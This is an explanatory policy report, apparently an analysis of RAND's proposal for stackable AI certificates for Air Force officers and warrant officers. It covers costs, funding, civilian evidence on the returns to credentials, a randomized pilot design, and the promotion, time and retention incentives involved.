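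For easier updating to help, the new module also has to be ready when the tool arrives, which could be difficult under Hegseth's order to give troops new commercial models within 30 days of release. Air Education and Training Command's *AFCDA explores AI-powered curriculum development to accelerate training* describes software that draws on training plans, Air Force instructions and task analyses to help develop courses faster. The software could save weeks of writing, but instructors would still have to test the new tool to learn what mistakes it makes, since the older documents wouldn't describe them.

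### Would certificates save money?

The saving depends mostly on how many people take each course. Suppose travel, meals and lodging for the three-week course cost $4,000 per officer, and each hour of new teaching material costs $10,000 to develop. Developing the 120 hours of certificates would cost $1.2 million. If the long course already existed, the Air Force would need to train 300 officers through the certificates at their home bases to recover that cost in travel savings.

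RAND expects certificates to be both cheaper and more closely tailored, but these aims can conflict. A version that costs $1.2 million to develop would cost $600 per officer for 2,000 intelligence officers, but $24,000 per officer for a specialty with 50. The Air Force could share the general lessons across fields and tailor only the exercises. For example, it could use the same slides to teach everyone about false alarms, but give maintenance officers engine data to practice on.

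Today's Students' *Stackable Credentials Backgrounder* says stackable certificates can also save people from paying for or sitting through the same material twice. This requires each school to accept what the others have taught. If Air University didn't trust the year-1 test and repeated the basics of false alarms in the year-6 course, the officer would lose that time.

Certificates also reduce time away from home more than time away from work, but a unit can spread the hours over a quiet month or postpone them during a crisis.

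### Badges, learning records and competency

Digital badges could show commanders who holds which certificate. According to Air Education and Training Command, a badge can contain the criteria for earning it, the issuer, the skills it covers and an expiry date. The year-1 badge could identify the software version the officer was tested on and expire when the Air Force replaced that version.

Air Education and Training Command has counted 17 communities with verified badges, including first sergeants, schools, and career fields. Badges follow a common technical standard, so people can keep badges from several issuers in one collection and share them on sites such as LinkedIn. Intelligence officers would need to be careful about sharing theirs, since a public badge could reveal which software their squadron uses.

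These records have been difficult to combine. A department working group set out to fix what the command called an "inability to identify, consolidate, and report relevant credentials." It produced a list of the credentials that managers of officer, enlisted and civilian career fields require or want. The list is a useful start, but commanders can't use it to find out who holds those credentials.

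The idea of a single record is also old. Air Education and Training Command (2013) included a "Master Learning Record" in its vision for Air Force education. Eleven years later, the Department of the Air Force was still telling the command to create or adapt a system to hold everyone's credentials. In its August 2026 guidance, the command again promised a "cohesive" learning system. RAND's pilot programs could use a spreadsheet, but a program covering thousands of officers would need a working central record.

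The department's move toward competency-based learning would affect the certificates more deeply. Under this approach, people advance when they show they have a skill, however long it took them to learn. *DAFMAN for a New Era* (Walcutt, Walsh and Covas-Smith, 2025) described a planned department manual on the subject, which would set standards for defining skills at levels from novice to expert, testing them and awarding credentials. Databases called learning record stores would collect results from different courses.

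Under these rules, the hours in the example would become estimates. An officer with a statistics degree might pass the year-2 data test on the first day and save 32 hours, while a colleague might need 50. This could save the Air Force a good deal of time, but the certificate's value would depend more on the tests. If a test is easy to pass without the skill, letting people skip the course makes the certificate worth even less.

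### Who approves a credential and checks its quality?

Career field managers work with the Air Force's credentialing office to find the best outside credentials for each specialty. A working group from all the services advises on how to vet credentials and the organizations that prepare people for them. An airman who wants the service to pay for a credential also needs a supervisor's approval. The supervisor must refuse if a move, a temporary assignment or other schooling seems likely to keep the airman from finishing.

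RAND's certificates would probably be mostly in-house courses, which are closer to the Air Force's badges. Air Education and Training Command develops each badge with the career field's manager. They decide who it is for and what skills it covers, work out how it fits with other badges, write the scoring rules, launch it and then improve it. These steps are sensible, but the people who design the badge also judge whether it works. A separate team, perhaps from the units that receive the graduates, could write the final test and keep it from the instructors.

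Civilian quality checks would help only partly. The U.S. Department of Labor notes that no comprehensive national list of approved credentials exists, although two main organizations, the American National Standards Institute and the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, accredit certifications. Accreditors can check that an exam is fair and that its questions match a defined job, but they are less able to judge whether an analyst can find a missile launcher under new camouflage.

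The U.S. Department of Labor suggests judging credentials by criteria that include employer demand, industry recognition, reasonable cost and a link to further credentials. It also recommends measuring results, such as whether a credential raises median annual pay by at least $10,000. Pay wouldn't work as a measure for officers, so the Air Force would need to measure their work instead, for instance by the share of planted errors they catch.

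The Department of Labor also warns against exclusive deals with a single credential provider. The risk is greater when the provider also sells the software. If the maker of the image software issued the year-1 certificate, the training for it might cover little that would still be useful after the Air Force changed suppliers.

### Who would pay?

The Air Force's main benefit for earning civilian credentials is Air Force Credentialing Opportunities On-Line, or AFCOOL. Under the 2024 rules, it pays up to $4,500 over a person's career for exams, preparatory courses and books. Participants can pursue one credential at a time, and those who fail must repay the money.

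Only enlisted members are eligible. An airman who becomes an officer loses any unused balance and has to repay the money for a credential still in progress. As worded, the rules also seem to exclude warrant officers, whom RAND considers a particularly good match for certificates. An enlisted cyber specialist who became a warrant officer would therefore lose the benefit.

A rule change in February 2024 opened leadership credentials to lower enlisted ranks but left officers out. Dayton Daily News incorrectly reported that it made "all airmen and guardians" eligible. AFCOOL enrolled 5,597 people in fiscal year 2023, up from 4,779 the year before.

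Its focus on enlisted members makes sense because one aim is to help people find civilian jobs after they leave, and most enlisted members do not have a degree to show employers. RAND would start with officers, for a different purpose.

AFCOOL's exclusion of officers matters only if the certificates are voluntary. AFCOOL can't pay for a credential that a job requires, so the career field has to cover it. If the Air Force required the image certificate for certain intelligence posts, the intelligence field would pay for both officers and enlisted personnel. If the Air Force only recommended an outside course, an officer might have to use veterans' education benefits or personal savings. Officers would not have to pay a fee for in-house courses.

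AFCOOL would also be a poor way to fund certificates for enlisted members later. Its $4,500 is a personal benefit, and under the rules, supervisors should not pressure anyone to spend it on the service's needs.

The Army did let officers use its equivalent program, but moved to end that in December 2024. Shane (2024), in *Army to cut credentialing benefit, drop officers from program*, reported that the Army planned to bar commissioned officers and cut the cap for everyone else from $4,000 to $2,000. An Army official said the aim was to put education benefits "on a fiscally sustainable path." At the same time, the Army planned to raise its annual limit on college tuition assistance from $4,000 to $4,500.

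The Army's costs came from a benefit that soldiers could choose to use. Spending would be easier to control if career fields chose the courses and the number of places, but they would have to fund them from budgets that already pay for other training.

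## Do stackable certificates improve skills or performance?

Most research on stackable certificates measures civilians' earnings, not their job performance. It suggests that a first certificate often raises pay modestly and that a second one at the same level adds little. The Air Force would have to run its own test of whether certificates make people better at military jobs, which it could do in a trial with about 50 units.

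### What a second certificate adds to civilian pay

Most of the gain from stacking certificates can come from the first one. Suppose a technician earns $30,000 a year, then $33,000 after one certificate and $33,500 after a second. The two certificates together raise pay by nearly 12 percent, but the second adds only about 1.5 percent.

RAND's *Building Ohio's Workforce Through Stackable Credentials* (Daugherty, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) studied people in Ohio who earned a first certificate between 2005 and 2013 in health care, manufacturing and engineering technology, or information technology. Among those who later earned more credentials, earnings rose about 16 percent from the first certificate and 37 percent in all, or roughly $9,000 a year. But about four-fifths of this group earned a degree within four years, so much of the added gain probably came from degrees.

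The results for health care separate the two. They show the average percentage gain in earnings for people who stopped at one certificate, earned another at the same level, or moved up to a higher level:

| Starting certificate | Stopped at one | Second at the same level | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncredit, from a technical center | 14 | 13 | 33 |
| For credit, under a year | −1 | 8 | 36 |
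| For credit, a year or more | 43 | 32 | 88 |

Each column describes different people, so the bottom row doesn't mean that a second long certificate lowered anyone's pay. Perhaps the people who came back for another certificate were those whose first had raised their pay the least.

Information technology is the closest of the three fields to AI, and its results were weaker. Certificates in the field did not raise earnings on their own, and people who stacked credentials gained 15 percent, compared with 46 percent in health care. A later study by RAND and the University of Michigan added Colorado. Its researchers wrote in Inside Higher Ed that people who stacked credentials in information technology had some of the largest gains. Across all fields, however, RAND's *Stacking Certificates and Degrees* (2023) reported "limited or no gains" from earning several certificates without a degree.

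The most useful estimate of a second credential's effect comes from Virginia. Meyer, Bird and Castleman (2025), in *Stacking the Deck for Employment Success*, found that earning two or more community college credentials raised working adults' employment by four percentage points and their quarterly wages by $375, or 4 percent. They followed people who graduated between 2009 and 2017 until the end of 2019. They compared those who completed a second credential with similar people who started one but didn't finish, according to the University of Virginia's *Castleman and Colleague Shed Light on Rewards of ‘Credential Stacking’*.

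Brookings' *Stackable credentials can open doors to new career opportunities* gave the wage gain from an earlier version of the Virginia study as $570, or 7 percent. The estimate fell by a third before publication, and the published figure could easily be off by a similar amount. The second credential could also be a degree, so the figure doesn't isolate what a second certificate adds.

Older work found even less. Bailey and Belfield's *Stackable Credentials* (2017) used national, survey and college data, and its estimates for holding several credentials were generally indistinguishable from those for holding one. Bahr and May-Trifiletti concluded in their review of the field, *Stackable Credentials* (2024), that moving up a level brings clear returns, while another credential at the same level brings few or none.

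Their review also shows that the civilian research is hard to apply to RAND's proposal because it hardly tests the effect of designing certificates to stack. Most studies count anyone who earned two credentials, whether or not a college designed them to fit together. In Colorado and Ohio, about a third of these people earned both at the same time. The few studies of programs designed for stacking found that students came back for more credentials, but researchers don't know whether the design also raises their pay.

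### Results for people who already have degrees

Nearly all officers have a bachelor's degree, and people with degrees appear to gain less from certificates. *The Market Value of Non-Degree Credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025) analyzed 37.7 million US résumés. Workers with one credential relevant to their job earned 3.8 percent more than similar workers with none, and each further relevant credential was associated with another 1.0 percent. The gain from the first was 6.8 percent for people without a bachelor's degree and 3.4 percent for those with one. Experienced workers gained almost nothing from further credentials.

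When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared people within the same occupation, the wage gain from a first relevant credential fell to 1.9 percent and the gain from each further one to about zero. This comparison fits officers better, since most would take a certificate to improve at their work rather than to change occupation. But the study estimated each person's wage from job title, employer, location and seniority, so the wage estimates wouldn't reflect someone getting better at the same job.

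The type of credential also mattered. People with one certificate or badge earned more than people with none, whether or not it was relevant, but additional ones added nothing. With certifications, each additional relevant one was associated with higher pay. We would expect this if certification exams and renewals verify real skills, which is a reason to add exams and renewals to the Air Force's certificates. Microcredentials, which are short modules in a particular skill, were an exception to the weak results for graduates, since additional relevant ones brought larger returns to people with degrees than to people without. RAND's certificates might resemble microcredentials more than college certificates.

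Newer Census Bureau figures are less favorable. Strohl (2026), in *The Role of Nondegree Credentials in Education and Training*, noted that workers at every education level earn more on average with almost any nondegree credential, except people with both a bachelor's degree and a certificate. Some of these people may have earned the certificate years before the degree, so the figures can't show how earnings change when a graduate goes back for a certificate.

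*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment, offers some evidence on AI certificates. Having any AI skill helped a candidate get an interview, but a certificate from LinkedIn, a company or a university helped only modestly more than claiming the skill without one. For office assistant jobs, university certificates helped applicants with less education more. Because the experiment measured interview invitations, it can't show whether the certificates improve skills or performance.

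### Did the certificate raise pay, or did ambition?

People who earn several certificates may be more ambitious than their colleagues, or have a boss who gives them time off to study. Either could also lead to a raise. A simple comparison of people with one certificate and people with two would attribute the whole pay difference to the second certificate.

The Ohio researchers used fixed effects, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Mapping Workforce Certificate and Degree Pathways in Ohio*. This method compares people's earnings after a credential with their own earlier earnings, so lifelong diligence can't explain the difference. It doesn't rule out other changes that happen at the same time. For example, a parent whose youngest child starts school may have time both to study and to work longer hours. Daugherty and colleagues acknowledged that more causal evidence was needed.

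The Virginia study used the same method, with people who didn't finish as the comparison group. For example, two technicians might each earn $8,000 a quarter before going back to college. One finishes and later earns $9,000, while the other drops out and later earns $8,600. The estimated effect of the credential is $400, because the first technician would probably have gained the other $600 anyway. That estimate is too high if the second technician dropped out because of an illness that also cut working hours, and too low if the reason was a good job offer.

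Levy Yeyati and colleagues adjusted for factors including education, experience, industry and location, but called their results correlations. They also tried to isolate the effect of credentials by using the number that people nearby had earned, which might influence a worker's choices without reflecting the worker's own ambition. That number predicted workers' choices too weakly to be useful. Workers also choose which credentials to list on a résumé, and are more likely to leave out the worthless ones.

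The better studies suggest modest earnings gains that depend heavily on the course. Darolia and McGuinness (2024), in *Workforce-Aligned Certificate Programs*, reviewed plausibly causal studies and found that short certificates in high-demand fields raised annual earnings by 0 to 20 percent, with some evidence that the benefits of very short health courses fade. Jabbari, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *More Money for Less Time*, compared how earnings changed after different credentials and degrees in nine metropolitan areas and found that longer programs did not always bring larger gains. Bahr and Columbus (2025), in *Labor market returns to community college noncredit occupational education*, found that returns to noncredit job training, which may be closer to what the Air Force would offer, also varied by field, type and length.

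### Credentials of uneven quality

Averages also hide courses that teach people very little. *Companies invent credentials without proof they pay off* (Butrymowicz, 2026) describes an eight-month Hechinger Report investigation of IronCircle, which ran cybersecurity boot camps through universities. One student had expected a voucher worth about $400 for CompTIA Security+, an established industry exam. In January 2026 his adviser told him that the program now recommended a new credential created by IronCircle, which she said aligned with the CompTIA one. A CompTIA spokesman was unfamiliar with the new credential and said the course would probably not be enough to pass CompTIA's test. IronCircle closed in June.

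The United States has more than 1.8 million credentials, by a 2025 count that Butrymowicz cited, so we can't judge how many are bad from one failed company. *Measuring What Matters* (Andreason, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis, used data on more than 10 million workers and found that only one in eight credentials succeeded when judged by wages alone. The share rose to one in three when the analysis also counted whether people moved up or entered the field they had trained for.

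An officer who took a poor Air Force course would lose time rather than tuition, but the officer's unit might rely on a skill the officer didn't have. IronCircle's partner universities took little responsibility for monitoring the boot camps. An Air Force school that put its name on a contractor's AI course could make the same mistake.

### Why pay says little about military performance

Officers are paid by rank and years of service, so a certificate would not change their pay whether or not it improved their skills. Civilian pay is also a poor measure of skill gains, because employers may pay more for a certificate as a sign of diligence, even if the holder learned nothing. The Air Force would learn little from that sign because it already has years of performance reports on its officers.

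Skill can also grow without a gain in pay, if an employer doesn't notice it or doesn't have to reward it. A second course may therefore build skill even though second certificates have weak returns in pay. This matters for officers because most of them would probably add certificates at the same level in different subjects, the pattern with the weakest results in civilian pay.

The courses also differ in length. Civilian certificates take from a few months to two years, while the imaginary intelligence officer's courses took 24 to 40 hours each. A few days of training may help less than a year of it, but a short course on the exact software an analyst uses could improve that analyst's work more than a year of general study.

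### Evaluations of military AI courses

An evaluation of a military AI course could measure whether students liked it, learned anything, or did their jobs better afterwards. Public accounts of the services' existing courses mostly report attendance, and Air Education and Training Command asked staff to rate themselves in its data literacy survey.

None of these figures measures job performance. RAND found military assessments of stackable certificates lacking, but the services may have evaluated individual AI courses more thoroughly than these accounts suggest.

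A test of knowledge at the end of a course would be an improvement, but it could mislead. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment points to a risk that a short course could make students overconfident. Those students could score higher on a quiz about false alarms but then accept more of them at work. The Air Force would see this only if it tested how well people do the job.

### A pilot that could answer the question

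The following design for one of RAND's pilot programs would suit a single course, such as the imaginary officer's 24-hour certificate in checking image software:

1. The Air Force recruits 52 units, each with about 20 analysts who use the same software, and tests everyone.
2. It pairs units with similar scores and missions, then draws lots within each pair. One unit takes the certificate, while the other continues its normal training.
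3. Testers examine both groups just after the course and again six months later, using new images each time. Analysts do part of each test with software that makes planted errors and part without any AI.
4. The units that waited then take the certificate too. The Air Force draws lots again, within each of the original groups, to decide which 26 units take a second certificate.

Assigning units by lottery keeps ambition from skewing the comparison, because a keen unit is as likely to end up in one group as in the other. If instructors can teach only half the units in the first six months anyway, a lottery is also a fair way to choose them.

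The lottery should select whole units rather than individual analysts, because analysts talk to each other. If one analyst took the course and a colleague didn't, the first might pass on the best advice. That would raise the colleague's score and make the course look less effective than it was.

The second lottery would measure what a second certificate adds, which is hard to isolate in the civilian studies. Every unit would already have taken the first course, so the two groups would differ only by chance and by whether they took the second.

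Testers should score everyone in the units that the lottery selected for the course, including analysts who never finished it. If the busiest analysts dropped out and weren't scored, the Air Force would be comparing analysts who had time to study with all the analysts in the other units. The testers also shouldn't know which units took the course.

The Air Force should decide in advance which result matters most. Two kinds of test on two dates produce four scores. If a useless course had a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on each score, and the scores were unrelated, it would have about a 19 percent chance of appearing to work on at least one. The main result should probably be the number of planted errors that analysts catch after six months, with a limit on how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. The test without AI would show whether the course had weakened their own skills.

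Software updates could make the follow-up results hard to interpret. If the Air Force replaced the image software after three months, a poor score at six months might mean either that analysts had forgotten the course or that the new software made different mistakes. To help tell these apart, testers could keep a copy of the old version for one part of the test and use the new version for another.

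### How many units the pilot needs

The number depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. Suppose the average analyst catches 60 of 100 planted errors and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is 15. About two-thirds of analysts would then score between 45 and 75. An improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would mean catching 4.5 more errors.

If the Air Force drew lots for individuals, each group would need this many people:

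*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when the course has no effect. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real improvement of 0.3, at 80 percent. The formula multiplies by 2 because chance affects the average score in both groups. It divides by the square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many people.

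Randomly assigning whole units takes more people than randomly assigning individual analysts, because analysts in the same unit tend to have similar scores. They share a commander, a workload and often the same habits, so testing a twentieth analyst from one unit adds less information than testing someone from a different unit. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation in scores that lies between units. It ranges from 0, when analysts in the same unit are no more alike than analysts in different units, to 1, when everyone in a unit gets the same score.

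With 20 analysts in each unit and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group needs 175 × 2.9, or about 510 people. That is 26 units per group, rounded up, so the whole trial needs 52 units and 1,040 people.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

| Assumption | Units per group | People tested per group |
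|---|---|---|
| 20 people per unit, correlation 0.1, improvement of 0.3 | 26 | 520 |
| Correlation of 0.05 | 18 | 360 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 42 | 840 |
| Only 10 people tested per unit | 34 | 340 |
| Improvement of 0.15 | 102 | 2,040 |

The tests before the course would provide a better estimate of the correlation and could also make the trial smaller. If units' average scores before the course had a correlation of 0.6 with their later averages, adjusting for the earlier scores would reduce the number of units needed in each group from 26 to about 17.

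If 3 of every 20 analysts transferred before the six-month test, adding one unit to each group would make up for the loss. Losing whole units would be worse, so commanders would have to agree at the start to keep their units in the study until the end.

One career field may not be able to spare 52 units, so the Air Force might try the course in only ten. With five units per group, the trial could reliably detect only an improvement of at least 0.7 standard deviations, or at least 10 more errors caught out of 100. If the course helped analysts catch five more, the trial would probably make it appear ineffective.

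Even the full trial couldn't show whether several short certificates teach more than one long course. That would require another group of units that learned the same material all at once. The difference between the two formats is probably smaller than the difference between a course and no course. If it were 0.15 standard deviations, the trial would need 102 units in each group to detect it. The Air Force would do better to choose between the formats by comparing their costs and the hours they take from other work.

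## Would officers and warrant officers have the time and incentive to take the certificates?

Most officers would have little career reason to take an AI certificate under the present promotion and assignment systems. Warrant officers would have more, because their job is to stay current in a technical field, but the Air Force has only about 245 of them. Both groups would have to take the time from other duties or their evenings.

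### How promotion and assignment work

Officers normally become first lieutenants and then captains after set periods of service, but they compete for promotion to major and above. Boards of senior officers read each candidate's record, mainly performance reports and a recommendation from a senior commander, and select a limited number. Officers passed over twice may have to leave. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it had selected 2,447 active-duty officers for promotion to ranks from major to colonel. Boards that choose so many people can't spend long on each record, so they could easily miss one line about a certificate.

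Teams at the Air Force Personnel Center handle assignments separately, matching people to vacant posts largely by rank, specialty and time at their current base. Lytell and colleagues found that the system treats enlisted airmen with the same specialty code, skill level and grade as about equally proficient. If assignment teams treat officers the same way, AI skill doesn't affect where an officer goes next.

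Officers also move often. Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Air Force Assignment Durations*, found that officers of every rank averaged less than three years at a base in the continental United States, although policy sets a three-year minimum. Their data went back to 2002, and personnel officials pointed out that older, shorter stays might have lowered the averages.

These moves take officers through command, staff jobs and schools. A companion report, *Considering U.S. Air Force Culture When Modifying Career Development Pathways for Longer Assignments* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), found that the Air Force and its people have come to expect frequent moves as a condition of promotion. An officer who wants to stay in a post two more years to use a new skill may reasonably worry about hurting their chances of promotion.

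Budget pressure could lead to longer tours. The Air Force spends $1.3 billion a year on the moves that Atkinson and colleagues examined, and they estimated that enforcing five-year tours for many posts in the continental United States would save $240 million. Longer tours would also make certificates more worthwhile, because a 40-hour course takes about 13 hours per year of use in a three-year assignment but 8 in a five-year one.

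Longer tours would work only if promotion boards stopped treating them as a sign of a stalled career. The companion report recommended new guidance telling boards to expect longer assignments. The department could issue similar guidance on AI skill without waiting for Congress, because federal law already lets a service secretary tell a board that the service needs officers with particular skills.

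### What happened to China expertise

Knowledge of China is a close parallel to AI skill because it is useful in many career fields and doesn't belong to any one of them. RAND studied it in *Building the Knowledge and Skills the U.S. Air Force Needs* (2026). Two of the researchers, Miriam Matthews and Cristina Garafola, discussed the findings in Federal News Network's *Having expertise doesn't always mean the system knows what to do with it*.

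Matthews said one of the clearest themes was that officers saw specializing as a career risk. During the Cold War and the wars after the September 11 attacks, regional work could pull officers away from the jobs and milestones that boards tend to reward. A pilot might have to choose between becoming an excellent pilot and an excellent regional expert. Airmen interested in China told the researchers they had similar worries.

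The Air Force also has no single marker identifying its China experts, so it can't reliably send them where they would be most useful. Airmen who had spent years studying the language and history told the researchers they were discouraged to see their knowledge go unused.

This is good evidence that specialists feel penalized, but weaker evidence that boards penalize them. People who have spent years on a subject may be especially quick to blame the system when they aren't promoted. Comparing the promotion rates of similar officers with and without regional expertise would be a better test.

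The career risk from an AI certificate should be much smaller than from learning Chinese. Chinese takes years to learn, while each course in the imaginary intelligence officer's path took less than a week and a half, so taking one is unlikely to make an officer miss a command. But the training can still be wasted, as in the China study, because an officer can finish a course that no assignment team can see and then go to a job that doesn't need it.

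Matthews also warned against rushing. She said the service had spent decades trying to build regional expertise as fast as possible while leaving tracking and promotions for later, and she thought a lasting fix might take more than five years. The service could easily make the same mistake with certificates, since a course is much quicker to launch than a change to the promotion system.

Some of the Cold War training that worked happened outside the classroom. Garafola described American forces rotating through Europe and training with people who had spent years or decades learning how Soviet forces operated. An AI certificate would probably be worth more if its holder then worked beside someone who already knew how the software fails.

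### Making a certificate count

A captain competing for promotion to major might spend 148 hours on certificates over six years, as in the earlier example. Another captain up for promotion might spend the same number of hours organizing a squadron exercise, which earns a strong sentence in a performance report. If the promotion board notices that sentence but overlooks the certificates, the second captain made the better career choice.

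The obvious remedy is to give certificates weight with promotion boards, but this could also reward quantity over relevance. According to Think Tank Weekly, a RAND study of the Air Force's 2023 overhaul of performance reports found that the new narrative format made it harder for boards to tell top performers apart. The researchers, who surveyed more than 10,000 airmen, suggested looking for ways to bring back quantitative indicators. A board with few such indicators might rely on the number of certificates, and ambitious officers would then collect the easiest ones, whatever their jobs required.

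Assignments are probably a better place to start. If the Air Force required the image-software certificate for a few intelligence posts that officers want, people would have a reason to earn it and would use the skill straight away. Few others would take the course, which fits RAND's aim of training only those who need the skill. Assignment teams would need a way to search for certificate holders and would have fewer candidates to choose from. A rigid rule could leave a post empty while a capable officer waited for a place on the course.

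Officers who want a career in technology need more than a preferred posting. In *Specialist or Technical Career Track Officers*, Clague (2025) reviewed how the Army and Navy select, train and promote technical officers. She concluded that the Department of the Air Force could let officers transfer into technical tracks, require specialized training and keep them in the same promotion structure as other officers.

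Keeping the same structure is simpler, and it avoids putting specialists on a separate career track that others might regard as second-rate. But it protects specialists only if boards value technical depth. A board that looks for the usual sequence of commands and staff jobs will still prefer the generalist. The department's talent plan has a separate career track for AI experts, but it will have the same problem if it relies on the same boards.

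### The return of warrant officers

The Air Force had warrant officers when it became a separate service in 1947, but it stopped appointing them in the late 1950s and the last one retired in 1980. In February 2024 its leaders announced that the rank would return, but only for cyber and information technology. The return was one of 24 changes meant to prepare the service for competition with China and Russia, according to *Air Force to Re-Introduce Warrant Officer Rank, Other Major Changes* (Lopez, 2024).

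General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said some people "just want to code for their country." He expected a warrant officer track to attract and help keep them, because it would let them see a future beyond the next assignment. He also thought software changes too fast for people to stay at the cutting edge unless they keep working with it.

The Air Force set up the program in 296 days, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and the first class graduated in December 2024. The service chose 78 people from 433 complete applications, according to the magazine's *Air Force Selects 78 Airmen for First Warrant Officer Class in 66 Years*.

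The Air Force's warrant officer corps has grown more slowly than early plans allowed for. Planning documents from 2024 showed that training could expand to 200 junior and 50 senior warrant officers a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warrant Officer Selection Rates Will Be Low with Fierce Competition, Few Spots*. By September 2026 the service had about 245 warrant officers in total, Wile (2026) reported in *The Air Force Brought Back Warrant Officers After 45 Years*. That is roughly one for every 250 active-duty Air Force officers.

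A shortage of dedicated posts is one reason to doubt that the number will rise quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Guidance Memorandum Reimplementing Warrant Officers*, dated February 4, 2026, requires the service to assign warrant officers to warrant officer posts. A day later, Lauren Courchaine, a senior Air Force communications official, told a symposium that "we do not have warrant officer billets today," according to AFCEA's *Next Steps for the Air Force Warrant Officer Program*.

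For the first two years, units could take on a warrant officer without giving up an officer's post. Courchaine said every unit wanted one on those terms, but requests fell sharply once units had to convert an officer post to get one. She hoped growth in the force might provide some new posts.

Courchaine also said that the program had no funding beyond 2027 and would have to show a return on investment. She had asked warrant officers for quantitative evidence of the difference they make, and she needed to explain how they differ from technically skilled senior sergeants. Certificates won't help much with either task. Time spent on a course brings no return until it improves someone's work, and a sergeant could earn the same certificate. A record of network faults that warrant officers found and others had missed would be more persuasive.

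### Do certificates suit warrant officers?

RAND's August report presented warrant officers as a natural fit because they could train while doing their normal jobs. Air Force rules also help keep them in their specialty, which is either communications and information technology (17W) or cyber operations (17Y). Assigning one elsewhere requires special approval from the head of the Air Force Personnel Center. A warrant officer who learns to check an AI tool for network defense is therefore much more likely to keep using that skill than a captain who may soon leave for a staff job.

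Promotion should also be less of an obstacle for warrant officers. They can reach the second of their five grades after two years, and boards choose who advances to the top three. Those boards compare technical experts, so a demanding AI certificate is more likely to stand out. The highest grade is capped at 5 percent of warrant officers in each component, which would be about 12 people if all 245 were in one component.

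In its August report, RAND proposes adding certificates to professional military education (PME) and considers them a good match for warrant officers. This is compatible with Atkinson and Clague's 2025 conclusion that PME would not give warrant officers technical mastery, because RAND would have warrant officers train in their units. The two reports would conflict only if the Air Force made warrant officers attend PME to get the certificates.

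Atkinson and Clague found that PME would prepare warrant officers to deal with people inside and outside the service. That could help a warrant officer persuade a commander to stop using a faulty AI tool, although discovering the fault is a different skill.

Certificates also fit better into warrant officers' education, which has three levels: the initial school, an advanced course and a senior course. The Air Force describes all three as "performance-based certification and qualification training." Certificates that warrant officers earn in their units could count toward the advanced and senior courses, which would give them a reason to finish the certificates. Even so, 24 or 40 hours is too little time to make someone an expert, though it can keep an expert up to date.

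This case is strong, but it applies only to a small group. The February memorandum covers the active-duty Air Force, the Air Force Reserve and the Air National Guard, but not the Space Force, and it doesn't extend the warrant officer rank to intelligence, maintenance or logistics. Frank Kendall expected the program to spread to other fields if it did well in cyber and information technology.

### What 60 hours a year would displace

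If the Air Force asked each of 1,000 officers to spend 60 hours a year on certificates, the total would be 60,000 hours, or the work of 30 full-time officers at 2,000 hours each. After leave and federal holidays, an officer works closer to 1,800 hours a year, which raises the figure to about 33 officers. The table uses 2,000 hours for simplicity.

| Who trains | Hours each per year | Total hours | Full-time posts |
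|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 officers, at about the average of the earlier six-year example | 25 | 25,000 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 officers | 60 | 60,000 | 30 |
| All 245 warrant officers | 60 | 14,700 | 7 |
| All 61,437 active-duty Air Force officers | 60 | 3.7 million | 1,843 |

These figures leave out instructors. The lost time, equivalent to 30 full-time jobs, would be spread across many officers, each away for about a week and a half a year. A large headquarters could probably absorb that, but a unit with one warrant officer would have nobody to fill in.

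The work that the courses would displace depends on the job. Suppose a fighter pilot flies three times a week for 48 weeks, and each flight takes 8 hours including planning and debriefing. Sixty hours of courses would then take the time of seven or eight flights out of 144, or about 5 percent. With commanders under pressure to get pilots into the air more often, that is a lot of flying to give up for training on uncrewed aircraft that haven't arrived yet. It may be worth giving up in the months before they arrive.

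A planner at a headquarters might make time for a 60-hour course by giving up meetings or routine reports, and could eventually save more time than the course took. If the course helped the planner save 15 minutes a day with AI, the planner would recover that time within 240 working days. But a good course would also teach the planner to check AI output more carefully, which takes time, so the benefit might be fewer mistakes and no hours saved.

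If commanders don't drop other work, people will take the courses in their own time, at about an hour and a quarter a week. This would hide how much time the training takes and favor officers with fewer responsibilities at home. As Air Force Times reported, RAND wants the department to check whether the training fits within people's primary duties, and it may fit a staff planner's better than a pilot's. The department could ask people in the first trials to record when they studied and what they skipped to do it.

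### Would certificate holders stay?

A certificate can encourage officers to stay if it makes their work more interesting or leads to a better post. It can also help them leave, since AI skills improve a job applicant's chances of an interview. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how useful the skill is to civilian employers. Many want people who can supervise AI agents, but few will care that someone can check one military image program.

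The evidence that certificates would help keep people is indirect. Allvin predicted that a technical career would retain cyber specialists. Atkinson and colleagues found a "retention paradox" in which career mobility improved retention over the long run, but stability in an assignment made people less likely to leave when it ended. Officers generally wanted fewer moves for the sake of their families, while junior enlisted members wanted more moves to develop and avoid stagnating.

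Certificates might give officers some of the development that comes with a new job without making their families move. But the RAND study examined moves and didn't test whether courses have this effect. People who move often may also be more committed to a military career to begin with.

The China study offers some contrary evidence. Matthews said that leaving people's expertise unused creates retention problems, especially when employers outside the Air Force want it. If so, assigning trained people to jobs that use their skills might do more to keep them than withholding the course. The Air Force's credentialing program for enlisted members will pay for one certification unrelated to the holder's main job, Dayton Daily News reported, but it is hard to see how a credential chosen for civilian life would encourage anyone to stay.

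A small change in how many officers leave would matter. If the certificates led 10 more of the 1,000 officers to leave each year, the Air Force would be short another 10 people until it replaced them, in addition to the 30 posts' worth of time spent on training. If the certificates led 10 more to stay, that would offset a third of the training time in the first year. No direct evidence shows which is more likely.

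The Air Force could require people to stay for a set period after training. Warrant officers who accept tuition assistance on active duty already have to serve at least two more years after finishing the course. A similar rule would be reasonable for an expensive university certificate in AI, but excessive for a 24-hour course on the Air Force's own software, where it would mostly deter people from enrolling.

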